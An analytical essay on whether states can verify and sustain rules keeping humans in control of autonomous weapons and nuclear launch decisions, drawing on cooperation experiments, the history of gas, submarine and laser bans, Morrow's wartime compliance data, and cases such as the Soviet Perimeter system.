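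Volunteers have also made unenforced promises to each other, mostly in games played once with each partner. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) gives the full results of Charness's Barcelona experiment with 252 participants. Promises worked well in the assurance game but hardly at all in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game without messages, cooperation declined with experience.

Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, found that promises had more effect in a prisoner's dilemma than Charness found in Barcelona. They ran 13 sessions of 20 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, who faced a different partner in each of ten rounds. Cooperation rose from 22 per cent without messages to 40 per cent with them. The payoffs may explain the difference between the two experiments. Charness's players gained 30 points by defecting alone,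 and mutual cooperation was worth only 20 points more than mutual defection. In Pittsburgh, players gained 10 points by defecting alone, and mutual cooperation was worth 30 points more than mutual defection. A promise may therefore have some effect when *g* is positive but small, although most choices in Pittsburgh were defections even with messages.

In other sessions, Duffy and Feltovich replaced the message with an accurate report of what the partner had done in the previous round against somebody else. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 40 per cent, the same as with messages. Messages worked better than reports in the assurance game, where a player mainly needs to know what the partner will do next: pairs made matching choices 84 per cent of the time with messages, 67 per cent with reports and 51 per cent with neither. A verified record of past attacks might therefore reassure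 a rival less than its supporters hope.

Communication can also help larger groups. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) studied assurance games in which a player's payoff depends on the lowest or median choice in the group. Such groups typically fail to reach the best outcome for everyone without communication, but free messages helped them reach it, and players frequently did what they had announced. In *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (2016), even a small charge made people send far fewer messages in assurance games, yet they could coordinate on the best outcome about as often as when messages were free. One interpretation is that players who chose not to pay for reassurance seemed confident already.

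### From students to governments

The sums in these experiments were small. At Harvard, a defection gained a player about five cents, and people took 1.3 seconds on average to choose a move. For the theory, the size of the gain matters less than its ratio to the value of mutual restraint, but that ratio could also be less favourable in a war. In the Harvard version with the least cooperation, the gain from defecting was twice what mutual cooperation added in each round. With a wartime *g* of 5 and a *c* − *p* of 2, it would be two and a half times as much. An air force can also lose so badly in one round that its opponent no longer has to fear retaliation, which could not happen to a student in these experiments.

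Students also got plenty of practice. At New York University they played about a dozen games on average, and after each one they saw both players' complete choices and signals, so they could learn how often bad signals had been false. In the first game, cooperation was 23 to 26 percentage points higher after a good signal than after a bad one. By the last game, the gap was more than 50 points. Governments fighting a war are more like students in their first game than students in their last, and they will not get to see the enemy's records when the war ends.

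Each student also decided alone. In a government, someone has to persuade colleagues to overlook an alarm, and takes the blame if the alarm was real. That could make governments quicker to punish than students, although a divided cabinet might be slow to act.

The largest difference between these experiments and human-control rules is in the quality of the evidence. A signal that is right nine times in ten scores about 7 on Sugaya and Wolitzky's measure of detectability. That is more than five times the score of an alarm that catches 30 per cent of breaches and goes off in 5 per cent of cases where there is no breach. Evidence about hidden software may be weaker still.

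Strategies that work well with accurate signals can be useless with inaccurate ones. Suppose a government waits for two alarms in a row before it responds, and its rival breaks the rule every month. If the government detects 90 per cent of violations, it responds after a little over two months on average. If it detects 30 per cent, it takes more than 14 months, and the war may be over by then. Keeping a running tally of signals would do no better, because seven in ten would wrongly show that a constant violator was complying.

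Firms with far more at stake than students in an experiment have faced the same problem and tried to get better evidence. Aoyagi and colleagues describe research by Harrington and Skrzypacz on illegal cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members could not see each other's sales. The members went to great lengths to share sales figures, and used sales between firms to transfer profits. Armies that want to keep a human-control rule would have to share much more sensitive information.

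## The historical record of bans on use and bans on possession

States have often banned only the use of a weapon, because an enemy can see use for itself and neither side has to open its arsenal to the other. A *use ban* forbids employing a weapon, while a *possession ban* also forbids making or holding it. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, describe both kinds in the history of gas weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but let governments stockpile them. The 1972 convention on biological weapons and the 1993 convention on chemical weapons extended the bans to development, production and storage.

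A ban on use suits a weapon that is easy to hide or has lawful purposes, because using it may be the only act that reveals a breach. American shops, for example, sell expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body, and police officers favour them partly because they are less likely to pass through the target and hit a bystander. So a state that bought a million of them would reveal little about its plans for war. The 1899 Hague declaration forbids only their use in war, and armies have generally complied.

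### What each kind of ban gives up

A possession ban can give more warning than a use ban. If inspectors find a forbidden factory, the other side may have months to respond before an attack. Under a use ban the stockpile is legal, so the first evidence of a breach is usually the first attack.

A use ban leaves both sides able to retaliate in kind. Many governments declared when they ratified the Geneva Protocol that it would cease to bind them if an enemy used gas. They could lawfully keep gas ready for that case, so a rival had no reason to treat their stocks as evidence of cheating. Under a possession ban, states that comply give up the means to retaliate in kind. A state that secretly keeps its stock then has a monopoly until the others rebuild theirs.

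The monthly prisoner's dilemma shows roughly how much that delay matters. Suppose a breach is detected immediately, but the victim needs time to rebuild its weapons and the violator gains *g* every month until then. With a *δ* of 0.95 and a *g* of 1, the threat of retaliation deters a breach only if retaliation would begin within 21 months. With a wartime *g* of 5, retaliation must begin within six months, or within one month if *δ* is also only 0.8.

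Possession bans therefore depend more on inspection than use bans do. By 2022, international inspectors had verified the destruction of 99 per cent of declared chemical weapons stockpiles. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union was building a new secret weapons programme when it signed.

### Compliance in a century of wars

The political scientist James Morrow has studied statistically how often states keep such rules during war. His *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) attributes compliance largely to *reciprocity*, in which each side answers violations with violations, and to treaties that make publicly clear what each side has accepted. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), a set of his draft book chapters, explains how he and his assistants assembled the data.

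They split each war between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991 into pairs of enemies that fought each other. They coded each side's conduct towards the other on nine subjects, including chemical and biological weapons, bombing, conduct at sea, prisoners of war and civilians. One case is France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. For each case they rated how serious and how frequent the violations were, how far the central authorities were responsible, and how clearly the acts broke the law. Morrow combined seriousness and frequency into four levels of compliance.

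Of the 947 cases for which the researchers had evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high compliance and 21 per cent low compliance. In the other 6 per cent, major violations were so common that the side effectively ignored the rule.

In over 90 per cent of cases, the two sides' compliance was no more than one level apart. Once one side had committed its first violation, the other had almost a five-in-six chance of committing one within five days. The link remained when Morrow controlled for each side's influence on the other and for the intensity of the war, since a brutal war might drive both sides to violations without either responding to the other. He could not tell how often the threat of retaliation prevented violations, because two sides that both comply may be restraining themselves regardless of the threat.

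Ratification alone made little difference to average conduct. But when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, they responded between 28 and 162 per cent more strongly to each other's violations than in other cases. Democracies also complied more once they had ratified, while other governments did not. Some of this may be a selection effect, since a government that takes treaties seriously may ratify only the ones it means to keep.

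Morrow finds in one passage that clear violations provoke stronger responses only when at least one side has not ratified the treaty, but later concludes that they do so in general. His data can hardly settle whether clarity matters when both sides have ratified, because they include only ten cases in which the violations were in real legal dispute. This leaves open how states would respond to violations of human-control rules, where two states can honestly disagree about what counts as approval.

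The subject of the rule affected compliance most. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on civilians. Morrow explains this ranking by how easily individuals can break each rule. A soldier cannot use gas unless his commanders supply it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian. When individuals commit violations, the enemy cannot easily tell whether their government is trying to comply, and retaliation can set off a feud that neither government wanted.

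Violations also tended to start early. The daily risk of a first violation fell by more than half within a month of fighting. Morrow expected this, because a state that sees an advantage in breaking a rule has little reason to wait. The risk may also have fallen because the states most inclined to cheat did so in the first weeks, so those still complying were the more law-abiding ones.

Morrow notes that many violations leave no record because people who commit atrocities often conceal them. If specialist studies of chemical warfare reported no use by a state, his team coded that state as complying fully. That is reasonable for gas, which is hard to use on a battlefield without anyone noticing. It is a serious limitation for rules on human control, because the dataset would also count an unapproved drone strike as compliance if nobody discovered that no human had approved it.

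### Why some limits lasted

Scharre led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In their review for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he and Lamberth sort the reasons limits on weapons succeed into two groups. A limit is *desirable* to a state if the weapon's horror outweighs its military value. It is *feasible* if few states have to agree to it and if states know exactly what it forbids, can obey it and can see whether others do.

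Scharre and Lamberth find that most successful bans concern weapons of modest military value, and that banning a weapon completely works better than allowing it in some circumstances and not others. States have largely obeyed complete bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, but wartime limits on bombing and submarines failed as warring states extended their attacks to forbidden targets. The treaties between Washington and Moscow often worked despite being complicated, but they had only two parties and set limits on weapons in peacetime.

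A ban on use can be complete without banning possession. The Geneva Protocol banned all use of gas in war between its parties but did not limit how much gas each could own. A human-control rule is partial by design, because it permits the drone and the strike but forbids one way of deciding on the strike.

Scharre and Lamberth see little or no connection between a limit's legal status and its success, and think that armies hold back in war because they fear reprisal. This is closer to Morrow's results than it first appears, since he found that ratification works mainly by strengthening retaliation. But their explanation of success is harder to test than his, because historians usually judge a weapon's usefulness after learning whether armies used it. They can then easily conclude that any weapon states gave up had little value.

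### Gas

The 1899 Hague declaration banned projectiles that spread poison gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas. Germany argued that the declaration did not cover canisters. Britain and France retaliated with gas. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the war, under 1 per cent of the dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

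By the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. None made significant use of it in battle, even while their air forces were destroying cities.

Fear of retaliation explains much of this record. Japan used gas in China, which had no gas of its own. Germany did not use gas in battle against any power that could retaliate with it.

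The threat of retaliation was enough to deter the use of gas because gas had little military value. Both sides expected that using it would bring retaliation without deciding the war. Gas still had some military value because it would have forced the enemy to fight in masks, and Britain planned to use it against occupied ports if Germany invaded. The British thought explosives would work better on the invasion beaches themselves.

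Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), offered another explanation for restraint in that war. He argued that military culture, meaning a service's established ideas about how to fight, predicts which limits it will respect. An army that has built its training and plans around artillery and tanks has little reason to push for using gas, even when gas might help. Fear of retaliation may also have mattered, but culture would explain restraint even when that fear was weak. However, an army may have neglected gas because it expected retaliation, so the effects of culture and fear are hard to separate.

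Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), traced the moral rejection of gas to an old fear of poison. That rejection may have held back some governments, but it cannot explain German restraint on the battlefield, since the same government was murdering people in gas chambers. It may have mattered more because it set gas apart from other weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that two enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking, but "some gas" would require them to agree on where, how much and against whom.

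In the model's terms, *g* was small, *d* was close to 1 for any serious use, and the stockpiles made *L* large. Governments could also keep gas in depots under central control, so there was little risk that a frightened junior officer would start a gas war.

### Submarines

Traditional maritime law required a warship to warn a merchant ship, search it for contraband and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. A surface cruiser could do this, but a submarine had to surface first, where the merchant ship could ram it or fire on it, and it had no room for another crew. The London Protocol of 1936 nevertheless applied the old rules to submarines.

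On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered all German ships, including submarines, to follow maritime law. Britain armed its merchant ships, and their crews reported submarines to the navy by radio. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that were clearly hostile, that sailed without lights near the British Isles, or that used their radios when stopped. As the war went on, all sides abandoned the limits.

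Violations could be detected, because a ship sunk without warning could send a distress call and its survivors could describe the attack. The rule failed instead because obeying it could get a submarine sunk and breaking it was useful. Fear of retaliation was probably weak as well. Germany had less to fear from attacks on its merchant ships than Britain did, since Britain relied more on imports by sea and the British surface fleet could already cut off much of Germany's overseas trade. In a similar mismatch in Morrow's data, Italy did not retaliate for the Western Allies' submarine attacks on its merchant ships, and he thinks it had no real chance to do so.

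The American case shows most clearly that moral objections to unrestricted submarine warfare did not stop a navy from seeing its usefulness. The United States protested in the name of humanity when a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in 1915, and it declared war on Germany in 1917, about two months after Germany announced unrestricted submarine warfare. Yet within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. The speed of the order suggests that officers had considered it beforehand, which fits Legro's emphasis on what a service is already prepared to do.

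### Blinding lasers

In 1995, before armies had widely deployed lasers designed to blind people permanently, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol banning their use and transfer. The ban has held so far, although the protocol does not forbid states to make or keep the weapons.

Permanently blinding lasers had little military value, because the ban allows "dazzlers", which blind an enemy only briefly but give an army much of the same benefit. The ban also required little change in military habits, since no service had yet built its tactics around blinding lasers and few officers would have lost anything by giving them up.

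Moral rejection seems to have been stronger here than in the other two cases. Scharre and Lamberth note that it is not obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him, yet governments treated it as worse. Fear of retaliation probably mattered less, though a government might reasonably fear that its own soldiers would be blinded.

The ban on blinding lasers is weaker evidence than the survival of the gas rule, because it has not faced a comparable test. No great power has fought a long war in which these lasers seemed likely to give it an important advantage. A breach would also leave evidence, since doctors would notice soldiers arriving with burnt retinas.

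### Where human-control rules belong

The Trump–Xi understanding, as Bessent described it, resembles a use ban because it covers decisions, not capabilities. Each side can therefore keep an autonomous mode ready and switch it on if the other cheats, as the powers of 1939 could have used gas if an enemy used it first. Those powers could rely on the threat of retaliation because they would have noticed a gas attack, but the victim of a drone strike may never know that no human approved it. A possession ban would not solve this, because inspecting weapon software is just as hard as checking whether a human approved a strike.

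In other respects the rule looks more like the one for submarines. It permits the weapon but restricts its use, and the restriction is hardest to obey in the most dangerous conditions. A submarine that surfaced to give warning exposed itself to ramming, and a drone that waits for an operator's approval may be useless once the enemy jams its radio link. In both cases the enemy can make the rule harder to follow, as Britain did by arming its merchant ships. A government that wants its rival to keep humans in charge therefore has a reason not to jam some of the rival's links, but few commanders would give up jamming for that.

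A high command also has less certain control over autonomous drones than it had over gas. If every drone carries an autonomous mode, a crew under fire might switch it on without orders. This makes the rule more like those on prisoners, where Morrow found much worse compliance. The high command could reduce this danger by locking the mode with a code only it has. A code would not prevent nominal approval, because any operator can approve without paying attention.

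One reply is that a pattern of strikes can show whether operators approved the attacks, even when a single strike cannot. Altmann's signs, inhuman speed and too few operators, are patterns of this kind. Attacks under total jamming may be better evidence, because the defender knows when and where it was jamming. If a drone attacks a truck that appeared only after the drone's radio link failed, no operator can have approved the attack by radio. The defender still has to rule out other explanations, since some drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect, and an operator may have chosen the target just before the link failed.

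Counting hits helps a defender detect autonomy when there are many attacks. Suppose that under heavy jamming, drones with human approval hit in 10 per cent of attacks and autonomous drones in 30 per cent (invented figures). If the defender treats ten or more hits in 50 attacks as an alarm, it would catch a side that always used autonomy 96 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 2.5 per cent. Such an alarm is far better evidence than those considered so far.

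A violator could still avoid detection by using the autonomous mode less often. If it did so in only one attack in four, the same test would detect it only 21 per cent of the time. The defender also has to know how often drones succeed under human control. If better guidance had raised that rate to 20 per cent without the defender's knowledge, the false-alarm rate would be 56 per cent. Patterns are therefore most useful for detecting routine violations in a long war, and would help least if a state saved full autonomy for one decisive operation.

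States could also base the rule on something an enemy can see. Scharre and Lamberth point out that Cold War treaties limited classes of missiles regardless of warhead, because a missile is easier to observe than its warhead. They suggest that governments worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could likewise ban all small armed drones. Altmann's doubt that states will give up armed drones they already own applies to this proposal too.

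## Nuclear command: why a state may keep humans in charge for its own sake

Wartime governments often wanted to break the limits on submarines and sometimes those on gas. Governments may not want to break a rule that only humans can order a nuclear launch, because a machine that launched by mistake would probably bring nuclear retaliation on its owner.

### Always and never

A state's nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never go off otherwise. Most measures that serve one of these demands weaken the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver examined this *always/never dilemma* in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons.

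Coded locks are meant to ensure that a nuclear weapon is never used without authorization. A warhead with such a lock will not detonate until someone enters the code, so neither a thief nor a rogue crew can use it. But if everyone who knows the code dies before passing it on, a loyal crew cannot use it either. A two-person rule forbids anyone to handle or launch a weapon alone. It guards against one person's madness, but it also lets one person block a valid order by refusing to carry it out.

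Delegating launch authority helps ensure that a state can always retaliate. If commanders may launch in certain circumstances without asking, an enemy cannot prevent retaliation just by killing the president. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority in this way, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). However, delegation also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war.

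Letting a machine decide when to launch nuclear weapons is an extreme form of delegation. The machine won't hesitate or refuse, and it can still launch after the government has been destroyed. But the chain of command also has to prevent unauthorized launches, as Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, and a machine that needs no order removes that safeguard.

### Weighing the two dangers

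Let *r* be the yearly chance that a machine launches on a false warning that a human would have stopped, and *H* the harm this would do to the machine's owner. Let *k* be the yearly chance of a decapitating attack, which kills or cuts off the leaders before they can order retaliation. Automation adds *a* to the chance of retaliating after such an attack, and the state values retaliation at *R*. If automation does not affect whether the attack comes, the yearly gain from breaking the rule is

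*g* = *kaR* − *rH*.

For illustration, suppose *r* is 1 in 1,000, *k* is 1 in 10,000, *a* is 50 percentage points, and *R* and *H* are equal. Automation then produces a wanted retaliation about once in 20,000 years and an unwanted launch about once in 1,000 years. Over thirty years, the chance of an unwanted launch is about 3 per cent.

The table varies these invented numbers. The last column gives *g* when *R* and *H* are both 100,000.

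| Case | *r* | *k* | *a* | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 points | −95 |
| Attack more likely | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 50 points | +400 |
| Attack more likely, but officers can retaliate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 5 points | −50 |
| Attack and false launch both more likely | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50 points | −500 |
| More reliable machine | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 points | +4 |

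With the starting values of *r* and *a*, a state gains from automation once the chance of a decapitating attack exceeds 1 in 500 a year. The state should compare the machine with its best human alternative, because the machine adds little if officers in bunkers or submarines would almost certainly retaliate anyway (third row). The argument for human control also depends on the technology and could weaken as machines improve (last row).

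Assuming equal stakes probably makes automation look better than it is. An unwanted launch could destroy a country that was at peace, while retaliation by a country already in ruins saves nobody. If *R* is half of *H*, automation is worthwhile only when the chance of attack exceeds 1 in 250.

The main purpose of retaliation is to deter the attack in the first place. If automation reduces the yearly chance of attack from *k* to *k*′, and an attack would cost the state *A*, the formula becomes

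*g* = (*k* − *k*′)*A* + *k*′*aR* − *rH*.

In the starting example, with *A* also at 100,000, halving the chance of attack raises *g* only from −95 to −92.5. Even preventing every attack would raise it only to −90, because a mistaken launch was ten times as likely as an attack. In the second row, where an attack is much more likely, halving its chance raises *g* from 400 to 650. Deterrence therefore strengthens the case for automation mainly in states already in serious danger.

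An automated launch system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. A government that automates its launch decision in secret gains no deterrence from doing so, which gives it less reason to break a human-control rule covertly than openly.

Inspection can still be necessary when *g* is negative. In the assurance game *g* was −1, yet a suspicious government still broke the rule because complying alone gave it the worst result. Nuclear launch is different because a rival's automated launcher doesn't make a state's own machine any more reliable. The rival's launcher could raise *k*, since it might also fire by mistake, but in the starting example *k* would have to rise twentyfold before automating in response was worthwhile. Below that level, the state does better to keep humans in charge whatever its rival does, and the rival can work this out without inspecting anything.

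### Two false warnings

On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training tape into a live system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles. Lin thinks an AI assigned to combine all the warning data would almost certainly have classified the tape as a real attack, because a realistic training tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Recognising the mistake required someone who could look beyond those data. However, Lin's conclusion depends on where the false data enter the system. A machine with its own connection to the radars might have registered that they showed no missiles.

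On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

These cases show that people can catch errors by using knowledge that a warning system lacks, but not how often a machine would have launched. Neither the American officers nor Petrov had the final say, and a careful designer might have programmed a machine to ignore an attack by five missiles. If each country has one alarm of this kind every forty years, an *r* of 1 in 1,000 means that the machine treats as real one in 25 of the alarms that a human would have dismissed. If it treated them all as real, *r* would be 1 in 40.

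Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that false alarms and accidents are now much less likely because governments have designed their systems so that preventing a disaster doesn't depend on one person. If so, *r* is lower too. People also make mistakes, and *r* counts only the danger a machine adds beyond human error. Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (2021) objects that defenders of human control tend to assume everyone is cautious, although behavioural research shows that some people take greater risks when they face a bad outcome. With a reckless leader or an exhausted officer in charge, a machine might prevent more mistaken launches than it caused.

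### How automatic was Perimeter?

The Soviet system Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, is the closest any state is known to have come to automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes. Once someone switched Perimeter on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was dead, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, the system passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

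On this account, Perimeter automated the delegation, but a person still decided whether to launch. The journalist David Hoffman reported in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners had considered a version without the officer and rejected it. Others describe the system as more automatic. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on Russian nuclear arms, told ChinaTalk that one country has an automated decision system, referring to Russia. Russia announced in 2011 that it had reactivated Perimeter, and it insists that a human is always in control, as Clingendael Spectator reports. Outsiders cannot check this claim, just as they cannot check whether a human controls a drone.

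Even if the officer was always there, his approval might have been a weak check. He would have been underground with no word from Moscow, and the machine's sensors would have been among his few sources of information, so everything about the situation would have pushed him toward launching.

Perimeter may also have made a hasty launch less likely. Veterans of the Soviet programme told the journalist Nicholas Thompson in 2009 that it was partly meant to calm leaders who might otherwise have fired on an uncertain warning. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait. In the formula, this would offset part of *r*. This purpose also explains why the Soviet Union would build such a system and keep it secret, since the reassurance was for its own leaders.

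### States that might choose automation

McGuire argues that removing the human would bring the United States "substantial risk for minimal benefit". Its officers train extensively to carry out a president's order, and its planners have prepared for the loss of the country's leaders. He thinks Russia might reasonably prefer automation because it trusts its personnel less.

Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, takes nearly the opposite view of authoritarian rulers. He expects them to be even less willing than elected leaders to hand over such a decision, and notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. But the political scientist James Johnson, cited in Clingendael Spectator, suggests that centralised autocracies worried about the survival of their weapons tend towards riskier automation.

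Both views can be right, because they apply at different times. A ruler who guards his power does not want to share the decision with a machine while he is alive. If he also distrusts his officers, he may want a machine to act once he is dead. Perimeter fits this pattern, since it did nothing while the link to the leadership worked.

A state might also automate to frighten others. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader who threatens nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, since carrying out the threat could be suicidal. An automated launcher makes the threat more believable because a computer doesn't take the consequences into account unless someone has programmed it to. They tested the idea on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, who read about a future in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens countries that come to Estonia's aid. All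 three studies produced some evidence that automation made threats more credible or more effective, though the results were inconsistent. Automation also had drawbacks for the threatening state. Compared with an ambiguous threat, an automated one made the public see that state as more dangerous and increased support for military spending.

The experiments measured reactions to a text, and a real government could question whether the machine existed. They still identify a benefit that the formula leaves out. A state that uses nuclear threats to win territory might value the added leverage enough to accept a higher *r*, but it would have to make its breach known to gain that leverage.

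Faster weapons create another motive to automate. According to Singer, leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and consider a response, and manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten. Some American analysts have called for an American "dead hand" for this reason, although Lin says nobody has seriously proposed giving a computer the launch decision. Shorter warning makes decapitation more plausible, but it also leaves less time to discover that a warning is false. If both dangers grow tenfold, automation is no more attractive than before. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, expect states that feel strategically weaker to accept more risk from AI in return for speed, so the governments most vulnerable to attack may be the most likely to break the rule.

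### Pledges that cost little

American officials needed little persuading to rule out automated launch. McGuire recalls suggesting in 2021, when he worked at the White House, that the United States promise not to let AI decide on nuclear use. Defence officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would let it. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out American nuclear policy, committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. Britain and France made similar commitments that year.

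On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. An official Chinese summary included the same point, according to BusinessLIVE (2024). The statement is narrower than the American policy of 2022 because it covers only the decision, not the information behind it. It has no legal force and no means of verification. Vaddi, whose office handled such matters at the time, wouldn't call it an agreement, but he considers it a success that both governments' accounts contain the same sentence.

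Singer thinks Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would have considered giving up the decision anyway. If he is right, the statement restrained nobody. It may still be believable, for the same reason an employer can believe Farrell and Rabin's job applicant when she admits a job would be too hard for her. The statement could also correct a dangerous mistake. Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists, warns that states may assume the worst and believe a rival has connected its warning systems directly to its missiles.

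Congress took a similar position in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins with a "sense of Congress", which is a non-binding opinion. In it, Congress praises AI as a way to strengthen early-warning networks and improve planning, but urges care. Congress then states a policy that the use of AI should not compromise three nuclear safeguards: the way the weapons function, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". Vaddi reads the last phrase as also applying below the president, so that a regional commander with delegated authority would have to act in person too. The section sets no penalty and creates no inspector.

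Congress has considered a stricter rule in 2026. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would prohibit using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added a categorical ban on using AI for the launch decision to its draft defence act for fiscal 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority accepted the text, which largely followed a Democratic bill. Senate Democrats then blocked the whole act in July to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*. The act's future was still uncertain on 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

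### A president who only sees the machine's answer

A state can follow the rule that a human must decide whether to launch, even as the judgement behind that decision weakens. Lin imagines a command system that involves no humans until the end, when it gives the national leader a high-confidence recommendation to launch. The leader decides, so the state has kept its promise. But all her information comes from the system, and people tend to defer to computers.

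Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that governments understand the danger of automated launch well and can prohibit it relatively easily. He considers it much harder to trace how AI in an intelligence network or a conventional sensor shapes what a president believes, and the president might not know that AI had played any part. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many others feed into them.

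Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command systems. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop said AI was already in use there, mainly in early warning and signal processing. They may be defining AI differently, since the workshop counted older rule-based programs. McGuire thinks AI belongs throughout the warning system and only the decision to use the weapons needs protecting. A better warning system could give a president more time and fewer false alarms, which would lower the risk of an unwanted launch without automating anything else.

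Saltini and Pan suggest measuring such risks with an *event tree*, a method from reactor safety that follows an initial error through each safeguard that could stop it. Suppose false threat data appear once a year. Automatic checks miss one error in 100, operators miss one in 100 of those that remain, and a leader acts on one in ten of the warnings that reach her. At these invented rates, the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 in 100,000 a year. If the operators come to trust the system too much and miss half of the errors, the chance rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 2,000, even though humans are still involved at all the same stages.

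Saltini and Pan would therefore have the United States and China set a ceiling on the risk itself, such as 1 in 10,000,000 a year. They think pledges of human control create false security. A ceiling would address the right danger, but it would be harder to verify than a pledge, because a rival would need to know every safeguard and how often each one fails. A government probably could not estimate so small a risk for its own system either, because the safeguards may fail together and there have been only a few serious alarms to learn from. Saltini and Pan accept that the risk may be impossible to quantify.

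Self-interest also gives states some reason to limit AI in nuclear command. Lin considers international limits fundamentally unverifiable, but he thinks states can manage the risks of their own systems by themselves. He favours using AI where mistakes matter little, humans have time to review the output, and operators can carry on if the AI fails. A state can follow this advice without any promise from its rival, but it has to notice if its officers' judgement slips. A government that never tests its officers may keep relying on their review after it has stopped working.

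### One mistake at a time

A state has a much weaker reason of its own to keep humans in charge of conventional weapons, because a single error does less damage and speed is more useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force makes 10,000 attacks, full autonomy raises its hit rate by 20 percentage points, and in one attack in 200 the machine destroys something that a human would have spared. Autonomy then produces 2,000 extra hits and 50 extra mistakes, which benefits the attacker unless one mistake harms it more than 40 hits help it.

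Singer gives a practical reason for the difference. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, and they had to find hidden launchers before the launchers could fire. Nuclear plans mostly concern large targets that planners have chosen in advance, so a machine's speed in finding targets helps little. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

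The Senate committee's draft reflects the same difference. For conventional weapons, it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a way for operators to supervise and stop the system, but it also urges the Pentagon to make the most of the technology. McGuire says the military advantages of automation make the Pentagon reluctant to draw firm lines beyond the nuclear decision. Trump and Xi's November 2026 understanding goes beyond that decision, so it involves restraint where *g* is more likely to be positive.

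The incentive to prevent a weapon's mistakes depends on who they harm as well as how many there are. An autonomous drone that attacks its own side's tanks hurts its owner, who therefore has a strong reason to prevent it. A drone that kills enemy soldiers as they surrender, or civilians in enemy territory, may do its owner little harm if nobody can prove what happened. A self-interested commander therefore has more reason to want reliable weapons than to require human approval of each attack.

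The self-interest argument is stronger for conventional attacks that carry nuclear risks than for other conventional attacks. Lin gives the example of an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the same satellites also support the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy could interpret the attack as the start of a more serious one. A state has good reason to have humans make that decision, even if it lets drones choose which trucks to attack.

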